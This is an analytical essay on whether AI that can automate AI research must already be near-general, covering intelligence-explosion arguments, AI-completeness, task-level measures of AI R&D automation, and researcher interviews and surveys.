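# Does automating AI research require near-general intelligence?

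## The argument that AI research is the only threshold

The single-threshold argument concerns AI timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach general intelligence, which is the ability to do at least expert-level work on virtually all cognitive tasks. Its proponents think AI only has to master AI research, meaning all the work of making better AI systems, from writing code and running experiments to choosing what to pursue. They expect machines that can do this work to build the machines that do everything else, including law, medicine and accounting. Critics reply that AI research is demanding in so many different ways that a machine able to do it would already be close to general intelligence.

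### How a company makes a model, and what agents do there

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. Each model is built around a neural network, a vast set of numbers that determine how strongly artificial neurons act on one another. A training program sets these numbers, rather than a person writing them by hand. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them slightly, over a huge number of attempts, until the network's output comes close to what its makers want.

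In pretraining, the first stage, the program feeds the network a huge quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the network's numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next word. The resulting network can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the company trains it further on worked examples, people's ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an analysis of what would follow if AI took over AI research, counts training on human ratings among the advances that gave models new uses, whereas other advances mostly made existing abilities cheaper.

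All of this uses compute, the computing power that companies also need for experiments and for running finished models. A full-size training run takes months, so researchers cannot test every idea that way. Instead, they test ideas on small models and use scaling laws, curves fitted to the results of earlier runs, to predict whether a gain will hold at a larger size. Something often breaks when they enlarge the model. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes the usual routine as taking a system that works, enlarging some part of it, seeing what fails, fixing it and enlarging again. Forethought estimates that such work on software has halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every six months.

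AI agents now do much of the routine work. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps using a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's main codebase in May. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two or three days.

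In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reported that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level prompt while people supervise, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 explained in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. These percentages call for some caution because Claude models did the rating, using a list of about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal records. Some 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to KSL's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

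People still set most of the goals. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude could match or beat skilled researchers at running a well-specified experiment, but was much worse than they were at choosing goals. Even so, AP (2026), citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year before.

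### The premises

Laid out in steps, the single-threshold argument runs as follows.

1. AI that can do AI research would soon produce AI that can do everything else.
2. AI research needs far fewer abilities, or far easier ones, than all work taken together.
3. So the ability to do AI research arrives earlier than general intelligence otherwise would, and timelines depend on that ability alone.

Let *R* be the year in which AI can do AI research, and let *G* be the year in which AI would reach general intelligence if people kept doing the research themselves. Let *d* be the number of years from *R* to general intelligence if AI takes over the research. On this argument, general intelligence arrives in year *R* + *d*. In these terms, premise 1 is that *d* is small, and premise 2 is that *R* comes long before *G*. If, for illustration, *R* is 2028, *d* is one year and *G* is 2040, the forecast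 moves from 2040 to 2029, and evidence that law or medicine is hard to automate would not move it back.

Both premises have to hold. If *d* were twenty years, AI would automate AI research early, but general intelligence would still be a long way off. If *R* were 2039, there would be little time to save.

The usual argument for premise 1 is that automating AI research would create a feedback loop. Forethought describes a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Soon after the first such system appeared, its owner could run far more copies of it than there are leading human researchers. The copies would find better software, which would make them more capable or cheaper to run, and so help them find further improvements. The loop would slow as the easy improvements ran out, and limited compute for experiments and the months needed to train each new generation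 would also hold it back. Forethought found that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In its model, that is enough for progress to keep accelerating even on a fixed stock of hardware, though Forethought stresses how much it had to simplify. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

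### Good, Karnofsky and Aschenbrenner

The idea of a feedback loop in which machines design better machines is older than the argument that automating AI research is enough to start it. The idea is usually traced to the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

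This is the safest form of premise 1, because the machine can do everything from the start, but it doesn't support premise 2. Good's machine starts on AI research only after it has surpassed people at all other intellectual work too, and he expected it to need a wide education. He thought it would have to be fluent in ordinary language, partly so that its instructor could teach it quickly and partly because something like natural language might be essential to scientific imagination. In the earlier *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) required only a machine "good enough" to be put to work designing a better one, after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He didn't say in that passage how good the machine had to be, or at what, and the present dispute is largely about those two questions.

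Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) proposed the idea of PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", meaning one AI system or a collection of them that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky introduced the idea partly to avoid arguments about artificial general intelligence. He thought something narrower, "as PASTA might be", would be plenty to make this the most important century in history. He argued that existing computers do not set off explosive progress because innovation still depends on human minds, whose number grows slowly. PASTA would remove that limit, especially if it were as good as people at finding cheaper ways to make more PASTA.

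Karnofsky's threshold covers all of science and technology, not just AI research, and he hedged his claim with "might". He sketched a narrow route in which developers could train separate systems for roles such as writing papers or criticising blueprints, then train "manager" systems to allocate the work and "judge" systems to assess it. But he also expected AI to pick up generic human abilities, like brainstorming or learning from a textbook, and to use them to learn science as a student does. A system developed this second way would not be very narrow.

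Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sets the threshold at AI research alone. "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," he wrote in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He gave two main reasons why AI research would be easier to automate. First, the work happens entirely on computers, so it doesn't depend on robots or laboratories. Second, he considered the job "fairly straightforward, in the grand scheme of things": read the literature, come up with questions, run experiments to test them, interpret the results and repeat. He pointed out that some of the biggest advances of the preceding decade were very simple. One of them, the residual connection, adds a layer's input back to its output. Another came from fixing a mistake in earlier work on scaling laws.

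He estimated that the hardware of 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and that these could compress ten years of progress in algorithms into one year or less. At the rate he measured, ten years of progress meant getting the same results from about 100,000 times less compute. He considered the shortage of compute for experiments the most serious obstacle, but he argued that automated researchers would make fewer mistakes, choose their experiments better and learn a great deal from small ones; the original version of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had needed only eight chips for a few days. The last step of his argument, premise 1, is that automated AI research would quickly fix whatever the first systems still could not do in other fields.

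Two features of the chapter make it an imperfect statement of the argument. First, Aschenbrenner conceded a "long tail": the last 10% of a researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate, and people would remain a bottleneck until AI could do that as well. He guessed that this would cause a delay of a couple of years. He expected AI that could do most engineering to speed progress up by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and AI that could do more than 90% of the research to speed it up by 3 or more. Second, he described the systems that would do AI research as already AGI, roughly a remote worker as intelligent as the smartest people. He allowed that they might have gaps in other fields, but a reader could accept nearly everything in the chapter and still think that automated AI research and general intelligence will arrive together.

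### What the objection would cost

The objection is to premise 2. Critics say that reading papers and running experiments may be straightforward to describe, but doing them well takes judgment about which questions are worth the compute, unwritten know-how, constant communication with colleagues, and a willingness to explore without knowing what will count as success. A machine with all of these would have most of what general intelligence includes, including the hardest parts. In the strongest version of the objection, AI research is AI-complete, meaning that only a general intelligence can do it well.

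Doubts of this kind are common even among people who expect fast progress. Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that makes training data for automating software engineering. He told Transformer for *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) that models were very far from doing fairly simple programming tasks on their own, and that automating all of AI research would be vastly harder. His first claim now looks outdated, but how much harder research is to automate than programming is still an open question. Clark thinks AI can already automate much of the engineering, perhaps all of it, but is unsure how much of the research will follow. He still puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, mainly because he believes the field advances by steadily fixing problems and seldom needs a radical idea.

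If the critics are right, *R* is about as high as *G*. Premise 1 may still be true, but it no longer helps to date general intelligence, because a machine that can do AI research already has nearly all the other abilities. With the invented figures from before, the forecast returns from 2029 to about 2040. Anyone who wants a timeline has to estimate *G* directly, so the difficulty of all the other kinds of work matters again.

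Nothing more is lost, because general intelligence could still do AI research once it existed, in a great many copies, and the step from there to superintelligence might be as quick as Good supposed. The years before general intelligence might shorten as well. *G* is the date on which it would arrive if people did the research, and people with 30,000 agents may get there sooner than people without them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, researchers who spend their time on direction and leave the rest to agents each steer far more work than before.

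The objection could also be only partly right. AI research might require most of the hard abilities but not those of a trial lawyer or a diplomat. *R* would then come before *G* by however long people themselves would have taken to build the missing abilities into AI.

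## What it means for a task to require general intelligence

The term "AI-complete" comes from complexity theory, a branch of computer science that defines exactly what it means for one problem to be at least as hard as another. It is easy to get the direction of this relation wrong, and when applied to AI research, the relation supports the single-threshold argument more than the objection.

### NP-completeness and reduction

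Some problems are slow to solve but quick to check. Suppose a university has to fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once. Checking a finished timetable is easy, but finding one may take an enormous amount of trial and error. Computer scientists call the class of problems with quickly checkable answers NP.

A reduction converts one problem into another. For example, the problem of scheduling exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once reduces to a colouring problem. Each exam becomes a dot, a line joins two dots if some student takes both exams, and each dot must get one of three colours so that no joined dots match. Each colour stands for a time slot, so any such colouring is a valid timetable. A fast method for colouring therefore gives a fast method for timetabling, which means colouring is at least as hard as timetabling. A problem is NP-complete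 if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it by a fast conversion. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

### Attempts to define AI-complete

Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), credits the term "AI-complete" to Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who proposed it in the 1980s. He lists John Mallery of MIT, who suggested that foreign policy is AI-complete, among its early users. In *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988), Mallery examined the expert systems of the time, which were programs made of hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules. They worked only in narrow fields that hardly changed, and they failed suddenly on cases their programmers had not foreseen. He also noticed that fairly simple programs could reproduce a specialist's knowledge, while common sense remained almost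 a complete mystery.

By 1991 the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, had an entry for "AI-complete". It described an AI-complete problem as one that requires human-level intelligence to solve, and is therefore "just too hard". Its examples were seeing and understanding language as well as a person does. Every attempt to solve these problems had failed because of the amount of context they seemed to need, even though both looked self-contained.

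Several researchers then tried to define the idea precisely. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who designed puzzles to keep bots off websites, proposed that an AI problem is hard if some people can solve it, no current program can, and AI researchers agree that it is hard. Yampolskiy remarks that this definition settles by consensus whether a problem is hard. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) added a person to the mathematical model of a computer, which let them classify problems by how much of the work the person and the machine each do.

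Yampolskiy's definition closely follows NP-completeness. He imagines a function that can answer anything any human mind could, and calls any problem that function can solve an AI problem. An AI problem is AI-complete if every other AI problem can be converted into it quickly. He proves that the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, is AI-complete by pointing out that a judge can put any problem to the machine as a question. Chess is not AI-complete because a board position holds too little information to represent a problem such as a legal dispute.

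The proof works only because the Turing test allows any question, so a test limited to small talk would not be AI-complete. A 1992 *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, which Yampolskiy quotes, called image understanding AI-complete if "interpreting" is taken broadly enough, but almost any task would be AI-complete if read that broadly. Yampolskiy's other candidates include dreaming and "change management for biomedical ontologies". According to LessWrong's glossary entry *AI-complete*, people mostly use the term just to convey how difficult a problem is.

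### Sufficient for everything, or in need of everything

Yampolskiy's argument about programming comes closest to the case of AI research. Suppose a machine could write any program from a description in plain language. One could then pass the Turing test by asking it, at each remark, for a program that replies as an average person would. Every AI problem therefore reduces to programming, which makes programming "AI-hard", meaning at least as hard as any AI-complete problem. Yampolskiy does not call it AI-complete because some programming assignments, such as "write a program to pass Turing Test", may be beyond people as well.

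The same argument applies to AI research. A machine that can do all AI research can build one system that practises law and another that reads X-rays, so the ability to do AI research is, almost by definition, sufficient for every other ability. This is close to premise 1 of the single-threshold argument, and a critic can accept it without weakening their own position.

The objection depends on the converse, that a machine must already have the other abilities, or most of them, before it can do AI research. Sufficiency doesn't imply this. The IBM engineers who built Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. They needed to know how to build a chess player, which is a different skill from playing chess. But this example doesn't refute the objection, because the engineers had many other human abilities to draw on.

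People confuse the two claims partly because conversions in complexity theory are so fast. A computer can turn exams into dots in a moment. Turning the ability to do AI research into the ability to practise law takes data, training runs and trial and error, and the time this takes is part of *d*, the interval between automated AI research and general intelligence. If *d* were an afternoon, a machine that could do AI research would be a general intelligence for all practical purposes, and the difference between the claims would hardly matter. But if *d* is five years, the machine can do AI research for five years while still being bad at practising law.

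Sufficiency does constrain forecasts in one way, because anyone certain that no method will reach general intelligence before 2040 has to expect either that AI will be late to master AI research or that *d* will be long. Sufficiency is trivial only if "all AI research" includes ideas that nobody has had yet. Otherwise, AI might take over everything AI companies do today, exhaust what current methods can produce, and still fall short of general intelligence.

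*When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found experts divided on whether AI that is very good at AI research would also succeed at many other tasks. Some participants thought it self-evident that it would. Others expected each new field to need its own costly data and adaptation. If so, a company could completely automate its AI research and still have little to offer a hospital or a factory.

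The clearest statement of the converse claim is *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett for Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. They argue that once AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will also be able to do most other jobs. As evidence, they took 14 tasks from a US government survey of what medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important.

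This evidence applies only partly to AI research, which involves no tissue samples or toxic chemicals. But AI research does require operating ordinary software, coordinating with a team and keeping a complicated project on course for months. Many office jobs require those abilities too, so Epoch AI may be right that much routine work will be automated first. But a machine that could do most routine jobs might still be far from general intelligence. The argument supports the view that AI research will be automated late, but doesn't show that it will be automated last.

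### The record of the label

People have been wrong before about which tasks need general intelligence, and chess is the oldest case. *Broken Promises* (Technology's Stories, 2018), a history of early AI, describes how pioneers such as Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky worked on chess, checkers and logic puzzles because their circle regarded these as the purest form of intellectual activity. Deep Blue won at chess by examining enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else, which showed that a machine can play chess well without general intelligence.

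Translation seemed a safer example of a task that requires general intelligence, because choosing between two meanings of a word often takes knowledge of the world. To translate "the box was in the pen", a translator has to know that a box would fit inside an animal enclosure but not inside a writing tool. Even so, networks trained on little besides pairs of translated sentences became good enough for many everyday uses. Language models trained on text of every kind have since taken over much of the work. The success of the earlier networks supports those who doubt that translation requires general intelligence, while the later shift to language models supports those who think it does.

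Language models can talk about nearly any subject because their makers trained them on text about nearly every subject. Yampolskiy's proof assumes a judge who may set any problem and a machine that answers as well as the best human mind. Ordinary conversation is much less demanding, so the proof doesn't imply that a model that can converse about anything can also do everything. The first widely used chatbots were fluent for years before they could finish a day's work on a piece of software.

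Programming is the most recent case and the closest to AI research. In 2012 Yampolskiy wrote that no program could do it outside strictly limited areas. Clark reported that by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was scoring 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, which is about as high as flaws in the test allow. He also reported that most people he met at frontier companies now wrote code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly had AI write the tests and check the code. Their reliance on AI is better evidence than the score, since professionals would drop a tool that only did well on tests. But Anthropic reported that the same models were still much worse than skilled researchers at choosing goals.

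The first machine to do each of the four tasks well did not have general intelligence. People had assumed that a machine would need the same abilities they used to do the task themselves. This is a reason to doubt the claim that AI research is AI-complete when it rests only on how many abilities human researchers use.

### Grades of generality

Critics reasonably reply that Deep Blue was narrow, but the systems that now write most code are the broadest anyone has built. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gave one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a range of hard problems. It turned a small keyboard into a games console on the first attempt, with no public instructions to follow. Asked for a business, it screened 22 ideas, chose one, and produced a sample of it by reading the public agendas of 201 local governments. It also rebuilt a notoriously difficult literature course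 that W. H. Auden taught in 1941.

Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, calls the result "Jagged AGI". His standard is an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he thinks Fable almost meets it. This standard excludes physical work and dealing with people. The gaps he found were mainly in taste and judgment. The first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless, the second was a children's game, and he had to point out both problems to the model. He also stopped the business at the demonstration stage, so he never learned whether the model could run it.

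The breadth of the systems that automated programming is some evidence that automating AI research will require even broader ones, but the evidence is weak, because that breadth may have been a by-product of how companies obtained training data. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, an essay on the order in which AI will automate different jobs, divides the history of AI into three phases. At first, developers trained systems for particular tasks. From about 2019 to 2023, they trained models on broad data from the internet, and the models improved at everything at once. Since then, developers have gone back to choosing what to improve, using selected data and practice problems. Current models got most of their breadth in the middle phase, when it took almost no extra effort to produce, and nobody has shown that programming well requires knowledge of unrelated subjects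 such as poetry.

The critics' claim also needs a more modest wording. No human AI researcher has general intelligence in the sense of doing expert-level work on virtually all cognitive tasks; most could not draft a merger contract. So AI research doesn't require expert skill in every field. Researchers could, however, learn another field if they put in the years. The plausible form of the objection is that AI research requires near-general intelligence, meaning most of the abilities behind expert work of any kind, including the hardest. On this view, a machine that could do AI research would mainly lack knowledge of particular fields.

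How quickly a machine could pick up that knowledge depends partly on its sample efficiency, or how little data it needs to learn a new task. CSET lists this as one of two factors that determine how well AI research skills will transfer to other fields. The other is whether a field can be learned in simulation or by automated experiment, or only by slow trial and error in the real world. A research machine that could learn law from a few hundred cases would already be close to general intelligence, while one that needed millions of examples could be superb at AI research and still remain narrow for years.

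### When the last ability arrives

Even if AI research requires far fewer abilities than general intelligence does, it may not be automated much sooner, because a task can't be automated until AI has the last ability it requires. Suppose a task requires *n* abilities, and each arrives independently and with equal probability at any time in the next 20 years. The *n* arrival dates divide the 20 years into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the last ability arrives, on average, one gap before the end, at year 20*n*/(*n* + 1).

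The expected wait is 19.8 years for a list of 100 abilities, 19.5 years for 40, and 16.7 years for five. Shortening the list reduces the wait only a little, as long as the abilities left on it are a random selection.

Much more depends on which abilities are missing from the list. The table compares a random selection from the 100 with the first to arrive.

| Abilities needed, out of 100 | Expected wait if they are a random selection | Expected wait if they are the first to arrive |
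|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.8 years | 19.8 years |
| 90 | 19.8 years | 17.8 years |
| 40 | 19.5 years | 7.9 years |
| 5 | 16.7 years | 1.0 year |

Leaving out the ten hardest abilities saves two years, far more than leaving out 60 at random. Proponents of the single-threshold argument therefore have to show that AI research doesn't require the abilities AI will be slowest to acquire, not just that it excludes many jobs.

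The example's fixed end date could mislead because it forces the late arrivals close together. If a missing ability instead had the same chance of arriving each year, regardless of the wait so far, and that chance were set so that 100 abilities still took 19.8 years, then 40 abilities would take 16.3 years and five would take 8.7. Cutting the list from 100 to 40 would then save years instead of months. The example also assumes that abilities arrive independently, which is doubtful because broad training improved many at once. If they all arrived together, the length of the list would make no difference.

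The example also treats each ability as either present or absent, so it leaves out the value of a machine that has 39 of the 40 abilities while a person supplies the last. It assumes that early abilities don't speed up the development of later ones, although AI that does part of the research is expected to do so.

Finally, it treats the order in which abilities arrive as a matter of chance. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* expects companies to put their best people on abilities that help with AI research, leaving public models well short of what they could do in other work for a year or two. To that extent, developers can get the abilities that AI research needs sooner, but only if they know how to train them. Training a model to fix bugs, where a program can check the result, is much easier than training it to choose a good research question.

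## The tasks that make up AI research

AI can take over research early only if it gains the hardest ability research requires early, so it helps to know what tasks the work involves. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. The entry closest to the job of a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". Its first task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything such a researcher does and is therefore too broad to show which parts of the job AI has taken over.

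### A finer list

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published a more detailed list in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). They compiled more than sixty tasks from published work and brainstorming, then grouped them by stage of research. Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the six groups as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

Each group includes several tasks. "Run", for example, covers monitoring training runs and fixing them when something goes wrong, maintaining large computer clusters, and keeping finished models available to users. The list also includes decisions, such as which experiment to run next, whether to commit a lot of compute to scaling up a project, and what to add to the company's main model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much AI companies delegate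 to agents, singles out these three decisions.

Denain, Kwon and Ho rated each task by how far they thought current AI automates it.

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps now and then, for example by looking something up or polishing text |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
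| 4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic used this scale for its August figures, so the 26% of work that Claude "led" was at level 4.

The ratings are the three authors' own judgments, which they call "quite subjective", and Epoch AI published them in a newsletter for its writers' personal views. Any percentage based on such a list also depends on how its makers divide the work into tasks. Suppose AI can do eight tasks out of ten. Splitting each of the other two into four would lower the automated share from 80% to 50%, or eight out of sixteen, without any change in AI. Denain and his co-authors split a task when they thought AI might master its parts at very different times. They took particular care over tasks that involve taste, because people disagree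 about those.

OpenAI sorted the work of its coding agents using Epoch AI's framework, which gives some idea of which research tasks AI does most and least. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, researchers increasingly used agents across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but rarely for high-level planning. Agents had also taken over some troubleshooting from internal support teams.

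When Anthropic interviewed its own engineers, they said they gave Claude work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring, and kept most decisions about design or "taste" for themselves. Usage can reflect preference as well as Claude's ability, since one engineer said they were less likely to use Claude the more exciting the task was.

### What researchers expected

Older interviews show the same division between carrying out research and deciding what to do. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers and engineers about their work and how much of it AI might do within five years. They described a cycle of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the result. One cycle often starts another. For example, if a new network design behaves strangely, researchers need further hypotheses and experiments to find out whether they have made a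 discovery or have a bug.

Six of the eight stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, yet these seemed to take up little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging filled most of the hours. AI could therefore save a researcher most of the working week and still be unable to plan or choose hypotheses, which determine whether a project is worth anything.

| Prospects for automation in 2024 | Tasks | Reasons the interviewees gave |
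|---|---|---|
| Easier | Writing a first version of the code, debugging, watching training runs | Coding assistants were improving, and many fixes are easy to check |
| Unclear | Planning experiments in detail, making existing code more efficient, organising training across many machines | Opinions differed on AI's reasoning and reliability, and much of the detail is missing from its training data |
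| Harder | Choosing research directions, interpreting results | These need deep reasoning in new situations |

Two of the eight participants expected that, within five years, agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of these two participants' own work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected only a modest effect on research, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

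The two optimists were much closer to being right. By November 2026, little more than two years later, Claude was writing over 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour, as Pistillo and colleagues report. Agent effort isn't the same as useful output, but this much of it is hard to reconcile with the view that AI helps only with routine programming.

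One of Owen's interviewees objected to separating the tasks at all. The interviewee said that when researchers try something completely new, writing the code themselves shows them every decision they have to make, which they need to know later when something goes wrong. If so, researchers who delegate the coding may get worse at interpreting the results. This problem matters most while people and AI share the work, because a system that did all of it could keep its own record of those decisions.

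Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). By then, most were debating what would come after coding. Seventeen described AI first getting good at programming, then working more independently, and eventually making scientific discoveries. A scientist at a frontier company thought a model that was really good at coding would already be most of the way to doing AI research.

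Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student added that most ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ideas in advance.

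Employees of frontier AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics answered that these companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors, and some company researchers acknowledged that people who already believe AI research can be automated are more likely to join.

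The numbers can't show who is right. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They recruited ten of the 25 through personal contacts and referrals, and others because they had published on self-improving AI. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted the answers for some of the charts. The interviews took place before most of the growth in agents' work at Anthropic.

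Owen cites a larger survey that is less favourable to premise 2. The AI researchers surveyed disagreed widely about dates, but agreed more closely that AI research is among the harder occupations to automate fully. People know the difficulties of their own job better than those of other jobs, so this ranking probably overstates how late AI research will be automated. It still counts against the view that the work is obviously narrow.

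### Better ways to measure automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, partly because existing tests of AI mostly cover software engineering rather than work such as generating and ranking research ideas. Companies could record how researchers divide their time, how many researchers they employ, and what share of research spending goes on compute. They could also list the actions agents may take without human approval, and survey staff about AI's role in major decisions, such as whether to start a training run or release a model.

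Each metric can mislead on its own. A company might spend more on compute because it wants larger models, without any work passing from people to AI. Time records would help show where people's effort had moved. According to The Decoder, human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, so a measure of only who writes the code would miss much of what people still do.

For premise 2, the most useful proposed measurement compares people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams, people would be adding nothing on those tasks. Such experiments are expensive because they require skilled researchers. Their results also depend on which researchers take part and which tasks are chosen, since well-defined tasks favour AI alone and long, ambiguous ones favour mixed teams.

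Company-wide averages can also mislead because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, AI might already lead every task in one line of research while people remain slightly involved in most of the company's work. They want companies to report automation for each category of task and to flag any such line of research. But CSET doubts that new data will resolve experts' disagreements, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Those who think progress comes from thousands of small fixes will take Claude's 26% as a sign that automation is close, while those who think it comes from a few rare ideas will want to know whether the 26% included any of them.

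### The case that AI research is narrow

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), whose authors include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI may well take over AI research before most other work because the research is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would also give a company a major competitive advantage. AI companies understand their own work better than anyone else and have more data on it.

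The first of these reasons, that AI research involves no physical work, is weaker than it looks because general intelligence also covers only cognitive tasks. It explains why AI might do research before plumbing, but not why it would do research before accounting or contract law, which are mostly digital too. The absence of customers is a more useful difference, because salespeople and therapists depend on how strangers react to them, and a company can't easily reproduce those reactions in training.

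Fast numerical feedback is a much better reason. A researcher who changes a training program can test the change on a small model and often see within hours whether the model's prediction errors have fallen. A lawyer may wait years to learn whether a clause was well drafted, or never find out. A company can also use these numbers to train AI to do the work, by rewarding it for changes that reduce the errors.

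But only part of the job comes with such a number. Epoch AI contrasts the tasks in common tests, such as adjusting a small language model, with the work of coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. Even apparently suitable tasks contain hard cases. Owen's interviewees put debugging among the easier ones, yet OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

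Competitive advantage and inside knowledge are reasons to expect companies to try hard to automate AI research. Their efforts could bring forward *R*, the year in which AI can do AI research, even if the work is as demanding as critics say. An earlier *R* would help the single-threshold argument, but it would not make premise 2 true, because premise 2 is about how much ability the work needs.

AI might also avoid some of the hard tasks. Epoch AI warns that future systems could make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss. As a small example, AI systems may not need to write memos summarising a project's findings if they can share information in other ways. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expected something more radical, an enormous automated search through the choices that go into building a model. A system that can test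 thousands of options needs less skill at guessing which one will work. But it needs a great deal of compute, which participants raised as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews, and it can only search for things it can score.

### Erdil and Barnett's objection

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett define abstract reasoning as purely linguistic, logical or mathematical work, including coding, proving theorems and writing reports. Reasoning models at the time seemed well suited to these tasks. If research consisted almost entirely of such work, AI might automate science before everything else.

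The medical scientist's tasks suggested otherwise. To see whether other research jobs were similar, Erdil and Barnett had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they required only abstract reasoning, complex computer use, or physical presence. It put much of the work in the last two groups.

Erdil and Barnett say research needs several non-physical abilities, including operating ordinary software, coordinating with human teams, and keeping a complex project on course for months. Operating software has turned out to be less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2025, since agents can do much of the work by editing code and typing commands. A company whose researchers were all AI systems would need much less coordination with human teams. The ability to manage long, complex projects is harder to dismiss, because any researcher needs it, whether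 human or AI.

The labels are rough. Erdil and Barnett count teaching physicians and conferring with health departments as abstract reasoning, although both involve dealing with people, and they had a language model label the 12 occupations. It is also hard to tell from a count of tasks which one AI will master last, and the date of full automation depends on that task.

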